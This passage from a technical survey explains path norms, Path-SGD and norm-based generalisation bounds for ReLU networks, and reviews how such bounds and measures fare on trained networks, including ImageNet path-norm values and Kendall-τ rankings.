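Training would also have to come close to the global minimum, and for looped networks no training method can do this on every data set, even with unlimited time. If an algorithm could always find the smallest network that outputs a given string, we could calculate roughly how large K is from the network's norm, but no algorithm can estimate K this way for every string. A training method might still succeed on the data sets people care about. Musat conjectures that, in networks trained with weight decay, the final sum of squared weights tracks the Kolmogorov complexity of the training data, and predicts that weight decay helps most on tasks with short descriptions, such as algorithmic reasoning.

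Jacot's theorem already covers real-valued weights and a common architecture, but it does not show that training makes Ω small. Ebtekar and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea that networks favour short programs, say it is not yet clear whether practical optimisers minimise this norm. Jacot hopes that near-convexity will help prove that they do. Preliminary work suggests that very large networks have no barriers between their solutions, so the main difficulty would be showing that gradient descent escapes saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

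One could instead penalise description length directly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there are training objectives for transformers whose minimisers compress any data set as well as possible, up to an additive constant, as the available resources grow. It also reports that such objectives may be hard to optimise.

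## Path norms: measuring a network by its input-to-output routes

Rescaling does not change the representation cost, because it depends only on the smallest-norm weights for each function. However, there is no known way to compute it for a large trained network. A path norm is also unchanged by rescaling, and it can be computed in milliseconds from any network's weights. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) introduced path norms and the first error bound based on them.

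A route starts at one input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at an output. The l1 path norm multiplies the weights along every route and adds up the absolute values of the products. The l2 path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\phi_1(\theta)=\sum_{\text{routes}}\;\prod_{w\in\text{route}}|w|,\qquad \phi_2(\theta)=\Big(\sum_{\text{routes}}\;\prod_{w\in\text{route}}w^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

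A large weight into a unit hardly matters if all the weights leading out of the unit are small.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit has incoming weights 3 and 4 and outgoing weight 2. The second has incoming weights 1 and −2 and outgoing weight 5. Multiplying the weights along each of the four routes gives 6, 8, 5 and −10, so the l1 path norm is 29 and the l2 path norm is √225 = 15. The sum of squared weights is 59.

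Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes its weights to 30, 40 and 0.2, and raises the sum of squares to about 2,530. The products along its two routes are still 6 and 8, because every route through a unit uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel. Both path norms are therefore unchanged.

However, path norms can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, merging two units with the same incoming weights can lower a network's path norms, as it can lower the weight penalty.

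### The link to weight decay

In a two-layer network with one output, balancing every unit lowers half the sum of squares to $\sum_h|v_h|\,\|u_h\|$. This sum is a kind of path norm that groups the routes through each hidden unit and uses the length of the unit's incoming weight vector. It always lies between the l2 and l1 path norms. In the example it is 2 × 5 + 5 × √5 ≈ 21.2, while the l2 path norm is 15 and the l1 path norm is 29. Some papers reserve the name "path norm" for this sum, including *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025). *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* also notes that the sum's smallest value over all networks computing a function depends only on the function. That smallest value is the two-layer representation cost.

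For deeper networks, Neyshabur and colleagues found a different identity. Let the size of a layer be the largest total of absolute incoming weights at any of its units. The l1 path norm is then the smallest product of layer sizes that rescaling can achieve:

$$\phi_1(\theta)=\min_{\text{rescalings}}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\;\max_{\text{units in layer }\ell}\;\sum_{w\text{ into unit}}|w| .$$

The same holds for the l2 path norm if the size of a unit is the length of its incoming weight vector. In the example, the hidden units have incoming totals of 7 and 3 and the output has 7, so the product before rescaling is 7 × 7 = 49. Dividing each hidden unit's incoming weights by their total, and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same total, makes both hidden totals 1 and the outgoing weights 14 and 15. The product is now 1 × 29, which equals the path norm. In a deeper network, one can normalise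 the units layer by layer, moving each factor forward until it reaches the output weights. No rescaling can make the product smaller than the path norm, because each layer can multiply the total over routes by at most its own size.

With the best scaling between layers, the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises is $L\,\big(\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F\big)^{2/L}$, so it depends only on the product of the $\|W_\ell\|_F$. Each $\|W_\ell\|_F$ includes every unit in the layer, whereas the identity uses only the largest one. Because of this difference, a wide network with three or more layers can reduce its l2 path norm without changing its function. For example, if the second hidden layer has a single unit, replacing it with 100 copies and dividing the outgoing weights by 100 reduces the l2 path norm to a tenth. The product of the $\|W_\ell\|_F$ stays the same, because the copied layer's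 factor grows tenfold and the next layer's shrinks tenfold. Neyshabur and colleagues used this construction to prove that wide enough networks can fit any labels with an arbitrarily small l2 path norm. No error bound for deep networks can therefore depend on the l2 path norm alone.

Copying units does not reduce the l1 path norm, but this norm also differs from the representation cost, because sharing units does not lower it. Consider a unit with an incoming vector of length 1 and ten outgoing weights of 1. After balancing, it contributes 2√10 ≈ 6.3 to the sum of squares, while ten separate copies with one outgoing weight each would contribute 20. The path norm is the same in both cases. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, at a given depth, every function a network can compute attains its smallest path norm in a network where each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They regarded this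 as a drawback, since people expect the early layers of a deep network to compute features that many later units use. However, the smallest l1 path norm is a convex function of f at every depth, unlike the deep representation cost.

### One forward pass, with an exception for max-pooling

ResNet-18, a standard residual network for images, has about 10⁵³ routes. That is too many to list, but we can compute the sum over routes one layer at a time. We replace every weight by its absolute value, feed in an input of ones, and add up the outputs. All numbers are now positive or zero, so the ReLUs change nothing. In the example, the hidden units output 7 and 3, and the network outputs 2 × 7 + 5 × 3 = 29. For the l2 path norm, we square the weights instead and take the square root of the final sum. The hidden units then output 25 and 5, and the norm is √(4 × 25 + 25 × 5) = 15.

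The shortcut fails for max-pooling, which many image networks use to pass on only the largest of several numbers. In *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) give a small network in which the forward pass returns 1 although the l1 path norm is 2, because the pass omits the routes through the smaller numbers. Replacing each maximum with a sum before the pass corrects this. The corrected calculation took 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18 on one GPU. The full list of products is still impractical to compute, and the software in *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (2026) handles it only for toy networks.

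### Path-SGD

Rescaling changes how gradient descent trains a network, even though it leaves the network's function unchanged. In the rescaled example, the first unit's incoming weights are ten times larger than before and their gradients are ten times smaller, so the relative change in these weights after one step is a hundred times smaller, while the relative change in the outgoing weight is a hundred times larger. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore compute very different functions after a single step.

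Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, proposed an update without this defect. Ideally, each step would lower the loss as much as possible for a given change in the route products. That step is hard to calculate, so they treat each weight as if the others were fixed, which gives

$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{\gamma_w}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w},\qquad \gamma_w=\sum_{\text{routes through }w}\;\prod_{w'\ne w}w'^2$$

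for the l2 version. For the first unit's incoming weights, $\gamma_w$ is the square of the outgoing weight, which is 4 before rescaling and 0.04 after it. Dividing by a number 100 times smaller turns a gradient ten times smaller into a step ten times larger, in proportion to the weights. One pass forwards and one backwards through the network give every $\gamma_w$, at about the cost of one extra training example per batch.

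The other motive was to improve generalisation. If the optimiser causes implicit regularisation, one that measures distance in a way better suited to ReLU networks might find solutions that predict better.

The experiments compared Path-SGD with SGD and AdaGrad, a method that adapts the step for each weight, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and SVHN (house numbers). The networks had two hidden layers of 4,000 units. Some runs started from deliberately unbalanced weights, made by rescaling randomly chosen units, typically by a factor of about ten. SGD and AdaGrad did so badly from these weights that many of their error curves fell outside the plots, while Path-SGD behaved exactly as it did with balanced ones. With balanced starting weights, Path-SGD often trained faster and sometimes reached a considerably lower test error. The exception was CIFAR-100 without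 dropout, where SGD generalised slightly better.

The unbalanced runs confirm a theorem, but the difficulty they test is artificial because the usual random starting weights are already balanced. The balanced runs are more relevant to the norm-based view, and they agree with its prediction that different optimisers should reach solutions with different test errors. But they do not compare path norms, so they do not show that a smaller path norm caused the difference in error. Neyshabur also reports lower test errors for Path-SGD in recurrent networks. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) adapted the update to these networks, which reuse the same weights at every time step. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) places Path-SGD in one family with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal to a fixed spread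 over the current batch.

Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, kept ordinary SGD but rescaled the network once, before training. They chose the rescaling so that gradient descent on the weights would change the route products as closely as possible to the way gradient descent on the products themselves would. On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks reached 99 per cent training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer passes through the data, and a convolutional network reached 80 per cent test accuracy instead of 77. Computing the rescaling took no longer than about one pass. The benefit was largest at small learning rates and faded as they increased. They leave transformers and optimisers such as Adam to future work.

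### Error bounds from 2015 to 2023

The error bounds use the l1 path norm. For inputs between −1 and 1 and a loss that changes no faster than the network's output, the 2015 bound on the gap between test and training loss is of order

$$2^{L}\,\phi_1\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{N}} .$$

The bound does not include the number of hidden units, but it has a factor that doubles with every layer. This factor comes from the proof, which removes one layer at a time. Capacity here means how well the best function in a set can match random signs on the training inputs, and each additional ReLU layer can at most double it.

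In 2018, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir reduced the effect of the doubling for bounds that use products of layer norms. They applied the argument to an exponential of the capacity and took the logarithm at the end, so L doublings contribute a term L ln 2 instead of a factor $2^L$. Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, extended this to path norms. They showed that one can rewrite any ReLU network so that the absolute weights into each unit add up to 1 and every input is multiplied by the l1 path norm. All networks of a given depth then share the same normalised form, and the path norm is a factor in front of the bound.

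Gonon and colleagues extended the bound to networks with several outputs, biases, max-pooling and skip connections (which carry a signal past one or more layers). Such networks may have no clear layers to remove, so the proof removes units instead. It must first rescale the weights, because individual weights can be arbitrarily large even when the path norm is limited. The bound does not cover the attention layers of transformers or smooth alternatives to the ReLU.

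| Bound | Networks | Factor multiplying $\phi_1/\sqrt N$, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Any connections, no biases, one output | $2^L\sqrt{\ln d}$ |
| Barron and Klusowski | Fully connected, one output | $\sqrt{L+\ln d}$ |
| Gonon and colleagues | Skip connections, pooling, biases, k outputs | $\sqrt{L\ln(5K)+\ln(2.5\,dk)}$ |

K is the number of values that each max-pooling unit compares. For 18 layers and the 150,528 inputs of a typical ImageNet photograph, the first factor is about 900,000 and the second is 5.5. With 1,000 outputs and K = 9, the third is 9.4.

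### The test on ImageNet

Gonon and colleagues calculated the bound for residual networks trained on 1.27 million ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-18, everything in the bound apart from the path norm and the steepness of the loss comes to 0.088, so the bound would be informative only if the l1 path norm were about 10 or less. The actual norm was 1.3 × 10³⁰, which makes the bound roughly 30 orders of magnitude too large. For networks with 34 to 152 layers, the l1 path norm was too large to store as a 32-bit number. Measuring classification errors instead of the loss divides the path norm by the margin, but this does not help because the largest margin on any training image was only about 30.

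Networks with few non-zero weights had smaller path norms. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining convolutional weights and retrained the network. After 19 rounds, about 1.4 per cent of the original convolutional weights remained, and the path norm had fallen to about 10¹⁷. Test accuracy was higher than the original network's for the first 11 rounds, and after 19 it was still far better than chance. A network can therefore predict well without a path norm of 10³⁰, but even at 10¹⁷ the bound is about 16 orders of magnitude too large.

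Part of the excess arises because the proof allows for a worst case in which a single input activates every route at once. In a real network, many routes are inactive on any given photograph, and positive and negative products largely cancel, but the l1 path norm adds up all their absolute values. A bound based on the network's typical slopes on real inputs could be much smaller. Gonon and colleagues also point to the l2 path norm, which was only 250 for ResNet-18, but by the copying argument of 2015, a bound based on that norm would also have to depend on the network's width.

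Another possibility is to penalise the path norm during training. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) proves error bounds for two-layer networks that minimise the squared error plus a multiple of the l1 path norm. It is an open question whether penalising the path norm could make the bounds informative for deep networks without reducing accuracy.

### Comparing two sets of weights

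Later work by the same group compares networks with each other. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, proved that if no weight changes sign between θ and θ′, then for inputs between −1 and 1 the outputs differ in total by at most

$$\sum_{\text{routes}}\Big|\prod_{w\in\text{route}} w-\prod_{w'\in\text{route}} w'\Big| ,$$

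where w and w′ are the weights in θ and θ′. This also leads to an error bound, but a looser one than that of 2023, so it does not narrow the gap on ImageNet. It is more useful for deciding which weights to remove. Removing a single weight changes the output by at most the sum of the absolute products of all routes through it. On ResNet-18, removing the weights with the smallest such sums gave the same test accuracy as removing the smallest weights, at every level from 10 to 80 per cent. When Gonon and colleagues randomly rescaled the trained network first, the usual method selected different weights and lost much of its accuracy, while the selection by routes stayed the same.

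The most encouraging error bound comes from a comparison with the random weights at the start of training. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, consider two-layer networks and replace the length of each unit's incoming weight vector by the distance it has moved:

$$\sum_h|v_h|\,\big\|u_h-u_h^{(0)}\big\| .$$

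In a very wide network, training changes each unit's weights only a little, so this sum is much smaller than the ordinary path norm. The bound also includes a term for the starting weights, which does not grow with width under a standard initialisation. Otherwise, the bound depends on width only logarithmically. Lei and Xie trained networks to tell the digit 1 from 7 and aeroplanes from cars, with up to 262,144 and 131,072 hidden units respectively. The bound stayed below 1, as it must to give any information about the error.

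These are easy two-class tasks, and training stopped once the training error was below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes, so the result does not cover networks that fit difficult data exactly. It also gives little support to weight decay, because weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

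## Norm-based error bounds and how they fare on trained networks

Besides the path norm, an error bound can use the norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is closer to what weight decay penalises. Both kinds of bound use Rademacher complexity, a measure of capacity.

### Fitting random signs

Toss a coin for each of the N training inputs, so that example i receives a sign $\varepsilon_i$ of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions F is the best match to these signs that any function in F achieves, averaged over the coin tosses:

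$$\mathcal R(F)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\;\max_{f\in F}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i f(x_i).$$

A set of one function has complexity zero, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1 and, for every pattern of signs, the set contains a function that matches it, the complexity is 1. With high probability, for a bounded loss that changes no faster than the prediction, the test loss of every function in the set exceeds its training loss by at most twice the complexity plus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$.

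Linear predictors $f(x)=w\cdot x$ are the simplest case. Suppose that w has length at most M and every input has length at most B. Then

$$\mathcal R=\frac MN\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_i x_i\Big\|\;\le\;\frac MN\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{MB}{\sqrt N}.$$

The equality holds because the best w points along the signed sum of the inputs and has the maximum length M. The next step holds because the signs are independent, so the cross terms in the squared length of the sum average to zero, leaving only the squared lengths of the inputs. The sum is a random walk, and N steps of length B end about $B\sqrt N$ from the start, rather than BN. The bound does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. With M = 10, B = 1 and 50,000 examples, it is 0.045 whether w has a hundred entries or a hundred million.

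### Peeling off the layers

For a deeper network, the proof removes one layer at a time. Suppose the last weight matrix has a Frobenius norm (the square root of its sum of squared entries) of at most $M_L$. As in the linear case, choosing the best last layer contributes a factor of $M_L$. This leaves the ReLU outputs of the layer below, and removing the ReLUs contributes a factor of at most 2. What remains is a network with one layer fewer. Repeating the step gives a bound that Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2015, of order

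$$\frac{2^{L}B}{\sqrt N}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W_\ell\|_F .$$

The bound does not depend on width because, for a given sum of squared weights in a hidden layer, the network matches random signs best when a single unit has all the weight, so adding units does not improve the match.

When all layers have equal norms, as they do when the penalty is minimised, the product of the norms scales as the l2 penalty raised to the power L/2. Limiting the penalty therefore limits capacity at any width, as the 2014 conjecture requires. But the power L/2 makes this limit weak in deep networks. Doubling every weight in a ten-layer network, for example, multiplies the product by 1,024. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that some such growth is unavoidable. If only the sum of squared weights is limited, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth, because each extra layer can amplify the signal.

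*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) replaced the factor $2^L$ with $\sqrt{2L\ln 2}+1$, using the exponential argument later applied to path norms. For 18 layers, this reduces the factor from 262,144 to about 6.

Golowich and colleagues also removed depth from the bound. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the largest singular values, a very deep network must have some layer close to rank one. That layer reduces its input to nearly a single number, so a shallow network followed by a function of one variable can approximate the whole network. If the product of the Frobenius norms stays bounded, the resulting bound does not grow with L, but it shrinks only like $N^{-1/4}$. Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many examples, compared with 100 times as many at a rate of $N^{-1/2}$.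 They call the assumption of a bounded product "quite restrictive in practice". A Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer makes the bound grow like $2^L$ again.

### Spectral norms instead of Frobenius norms

The Frobenius norm counts every singular value of a matrix, although a layer cannot stretch any signal by more than the largest one, known as the spectral norm and written $\|W\|_\sigma$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of order

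$$\frac{B}{\sqrt N}\Big(\prod_{\ell}\|W_\ell\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_{\ell}\Big(\frac{\|W_\ell\|_{2,1}}{\|W_\ell\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\|W\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in the layer. The product of spectral norms limits how far the whole network can stretch the distance between two inputs. The other factor comes from a counting argument. Bartlett and colleagues approximate every allowed weight matrix by one from a finite list, and track how later layers stretch the approximation errors. The more a layer's weights are spread over its units, the longer its list has to be.

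This second factor is at least $L^{3/2}$, so the bound still depends on depth. Some such factor is necessary, since Golowich and colleagues proved that capacity can grow with the square root of the width if only the spectral norms are limited. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) shows that limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others is enough to remove the dependence on width and input dimension. This builds on a result for a simpler set of predictors, for which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the square of the norm divided by the error.

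Which bound is smallest depends on the weights. The table compares the bounds for two networks, each with four 100-by-100 weight matrices followed by an output unit whose incoming weights have length 1. In the first network, all singular values of the four matrices are 1. In the second, each matrix has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0, and its weights are spread evenly over the units. The table entries are the factors that multiply $B/\sqrt N$, without constants and logarithms.

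| Bound | Explicit factor for depth | Explicit factor for width | All singular values 1 | Rank one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | $2^L$ | none | 320,000 | 32 |
| Golowich and colleagues | $\sqrt L$ | none | 36,000 | 3.6 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | at least $L^{3/2}$ | logarithmic | 810 | 87 |

A bound with no explicit factor for width can still grow with width, because the norms can. In the first network, for example, each Frobenius norm is the square root of the width. The Frobenius bound is tighter when the matrices are close to low rank, which weight decay encourages.

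In classification, multiplying the last layer by ten makes every score and margin ten times larger but changes no decision. Norm-based bounds therefore divide the norms by a margin γ, and limit the test error to this ratio plus the share of training examples with a margin below γ. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound based on margins must also divide by the norm. Otherwise, scaling up the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small.

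### The numbers are far too large

One can test these bounds by checking whether their values are small enough to guarantee anything, and whether networks with smaller values generalise better. Smaller values could go with better generalisation even if all the values are enormous.

Bounds based on layer norms are no tighter than the one based on the l1 path norm, which is about 30 orders of magnitude too large for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computed a recent norm-based bound for two trained networks. The bound was about 3 × 10⁸ per cent for a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.50 per cent, and about 4 × 10²¹ per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84 per cent.

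Their own error bounds for the same two networks were 1.79 per cent and 17.36 per cent. To get each bound, they trained a second network on a random part of the data, tested it on the rest, and counted how often it disagreed with the original network on further, unlabelled images. This method bounds a network's error but does not explain why the network generalises.

A tight bound based on a complexity measure may still not explain why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined some of the tightest bounds for deep networks, which are computed by compressing the trained network and include a complexity term that grows with the length of its compressed description. As the training set grew, this term stayed almost constant on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most of the bound's value came from training errors that the compression had introduced.

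### Ranking trained networks

Early results on ranking were encouraging. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels and measured the product of its spectral norms during training. The product tracked the gap between test and training error, while the l2 norm of the weights did not. It kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The normalised margins also ranked MNIST as easier than CIFAR-10, and true labels as easier than random ones. Weight decay had little effect on the margins or the test error.

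These comparisons are mostly between different data sets. Ranking networks that have all fitted the same true labels is harder, and Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser and strength of weight decay. Three choices for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a second data set, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training when the loss reached about 0.01, because stopping at different losses would itself cause differences in test error. Nearly all the networks had a training accuracy above 99 per cent, but their test accuracies varied widely.

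"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" tested more than 40 measures by comparing networks in pairs. For each measure, it checked whether the network with the larger value also had the larger gap between test and training error. The score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for random guessing and −1 for a perfectly reversed ranking.

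A high score can be misleading because depth has a large effect on the generalisation gap. A measure that reflected only depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a controlled score by comparing only networks that differ in a single setting and averaging the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this score.

| Measure | All pairs | Controlled | Only depth differs | Only width differs | Only weight decay differs |
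|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.338 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.170 | 0.124 |
| Frobenius distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.166 | −0.669 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.073 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | −0.171 | 0 |

The path norm does best among these, ordering about 69 per cent of all pairs correctly. Its score is positive for every setting, and its controlled score is slightly above that of ranking networks by their true gaps with random errors of about five percentage points added. The best measure of sharpness, which reflects how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error, reached a controlled score of 0.516.

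The spectral bound is worse than guessing at ranking networks by their generalisation gap, mainly because of depth. Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, but the bound contains a product over layers, which tends to grow with each added layer. Bartlett and colleagues' successful comparison used only one architecture, so it could not reveal this failure.

The norm closest to the weight-decay penalty scores little better than chance. Its score for width, −0.170, is especially hard to reconcile with the 2014 conjecture that extra units let a network fit the same data with smaller weights overall. The number of weights has almost the same score, which suggests that the norm nearly always rose with width while the gap tended to shrink. Random starting weights are a likely reason, because their total size grows with width whether or not training uses them. But subtracting them does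 not improve the measure. The distance from the starting weights has a clearly negative score, which remained negative among networks trained without weight decay.

In the last column, where the networks differed only in the strength of weight decay, ranking them by that strength scored 0.735, but ranking them by the norm of their final weights scored 0.124. Weight decay therefore cannot have worked in these networks simply by making the final weights smaller.

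Jiang and colleagues warn that their controlled score is only a small step towards finding causes. An average over settings can also hide a failure in one of them. For example, the path norm scored just 0.049 when only the learning rate differed. Zhang and Louis take this comparison and one by Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) as evidence that no single measure explains generalisation under every change to training. They add that such comparisons often check whether a measure moves in the right direction but not how far it moves.

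### Norms that grow with the training set

The networks in the main comparison were all trained on the same number of examples. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, varied this number. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer on MNIST, using SGD with one example per step, until the networks classified 99 per cent of the training set with a margin of at least 10.

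As the training set size N grew, the test error fell like $N^{-0.43}$. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $N^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to N. This growth outweighed the factor $1/\sqrt N$ in the spectral bound, so the bound rose like $N^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of 2.7 but increased the bound by a factor of 4.8.

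Bounds that count weights are also far too large, but they shrink as the number of training examples, N, grows. Replacing the count with norms removed the dependence on width but introduced a dependence on the data, because the norms grow with N. This growth is weaker with larger batches, and it does not depend on noisy labels. Nor does it require a classification loss that pushes the weights to grow without limit, since the distance from the starting weights also increased with N under the squared error.

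### An example where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter blame the looseness of Rademacher bounds on the method of proof. These bounds use uniform convergence, which limits the gap between training and test error for all functions in a set at once. Restricting the set to functions with low norm, or even to those the training algorithm produces, can tighten the bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that it may still be too loose to be useful.

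Their simplest example is a linear classifier trained on N examples. A few coordinates of each example carry the signal $2yu$, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt N$. The other D coordinates are Gaussian noise with a squared length of about 32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label. The learned weights are therefore $2Nu$ on the signal coordinates and a sum of N noise vectors on the rest.

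On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the score in favour of the correct class. If D is 1,000 times N, the noise typically contributes about 1 in either direction, because the new noise is nearly perpendicular to everything in the training set, so the classifier is almost always right. The weights include each training example's own noise vector, so on a training example the noise adds about 32 and the score is about 36.

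Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the label, changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. The reversed data set is as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound has to hold for almost all data sets and, on each of them, for every function that training might produce. It therefore has to allow for this classifier on the reversed data, where the gap between training and test error is close to 100 per cent. Excluding the reversed data sets does not help, because each classifier has a different one.

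The norm has the same problem. The learned weights have a norm of about $6\sqrt N$, so the linear bound $MB/\sqrt N$, divided by the margin of 36, stays at about 0.94 as $N$ grows.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples $N$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified all of them. The learned boundary lay between the spheres almost everywhere but bent around each training point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale and irregular on a very small one.

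Their result covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do, and leaves open whether a one-sided bound could work. It also concerns training without an explicit penalty, and they state that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent includes regularisation such as weight decay. This exception matters here because most of the theory of representation costs is about penalised training. For two-layer networks at the global minimum of the penalised loss, Parhi and Nowak have already shown that limiting a norm can give guarantees that improve with N at nearly the best possible rate. No comparable result covers the deep networks in these experiments.

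### Small changes in training reverse the trend

Zhang and Louis tested whether the measures are stable under changes that hardly affect a network's predictions. They focused on the path norm because it is often considered the best of the norm-based measures. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They changed only the optimiser or the learning rate, which barely affected the test error.

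| Training method | Path norm with few examples | Trend as examples are added |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | about 10⁵ | falls steadily, faster than the test error |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | about 0.1 | changes direction |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences. After the network had fitted every training example, the path norm slowly fell under SGD but rose under Adam with the same learning rate. When Zhang and Louis replaced more labels with wrong ones, the path norm rose or fell depending on Adam's learning rate, even though the task became harder.

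They suggest an explanation from linear regression, where the way a norm changes with N depends on both the norm measured and the norm that training minimises. If training finds the exact fit with the smallest l_p norm, for p between 1 and 2, the l_r norm of that fit keeps growing with N when r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off when r is above it. A different optimiser or learning rate may change what a deep network implicitly minimises, and therefore how its path norm changes with N.

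Normalisation layers cause a further difficulty because they rescale signals inside the network, which cancels the scale of the weights before them. A network can therefore compute the same function with much larger weights. Zhang and Louis proved that two training runs with suitably matched schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights in one become arbitrarily large. Any measure based on the raw size of the weights then grows in that run, even though both runs make the same predictions.

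For comparison, they used a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. The smaller this probability, the larger the bound. The bound stayed close to the test error and followed it as they added examples or wrong labels. It also correctly ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in increasing order of difficulty.

This comparison is not entirely fair to the path norm. The probability does not depend on the optimiser or the learning rate, so it could not have failed that part of the test. Zhang and Louis estimated it with a model of infinitely wide networks, on versions of the data sets with only two classes. They acknowledge that this model misses whatever finite networks gain by learning features. A measure can also be stable but predict generalisation poorly. The number of weights was among the most stable measures they tested, but it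 ranked networks worse than guessing in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

The results are evidence against measuring a network's complexity from its weights, but they don't show that norms are irrelevant. The norm of the trained weights is only an upper bound on the function's representation cost, and the bound may be very loose. Nobody can compute the representation cost for a ResNet-50, so the experiments on trained networks don't show whether it would rank networks correctly.

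### Error plotted against the norm

The results are more favourable to the norm-based view in simpler models, where the smallest norm is easy to compute. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression and random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with fixed random hidden units, and calculated how test error relates to the squared l2 norm of the trained weights. Their paper, *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, was later published as *The φ Curve*.

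Suppose one keeps the training set fixed and adds random features, always choosing the smallest-norm weights that minimise the training error. As the number of features grows, the test error shows double descent, and the norm peaks at the same place as the error. Before the peak, the error plotted against the norm follows the classical U-shaped curve. Beyond it, extra features reduce the norm again, and the error falls almost linearly with the norm. The smaller norms of the larger models thus explain the second descent. The 2014 conjecture proposed the same mechanism for neural networks.

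The norm does not determine the error by itself, however. The curve passes through the same norm twice, once with fewer features than examples and once with more. In the random-feature experiments, the larger model had the lower error at equal norm. In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the order is reversed. There the number of inputs d is fixed and the number of examples varies. If the true weights have squared norm b, the noise has variance σ² and the fitted weights have squared norm s, the error above the noise level is

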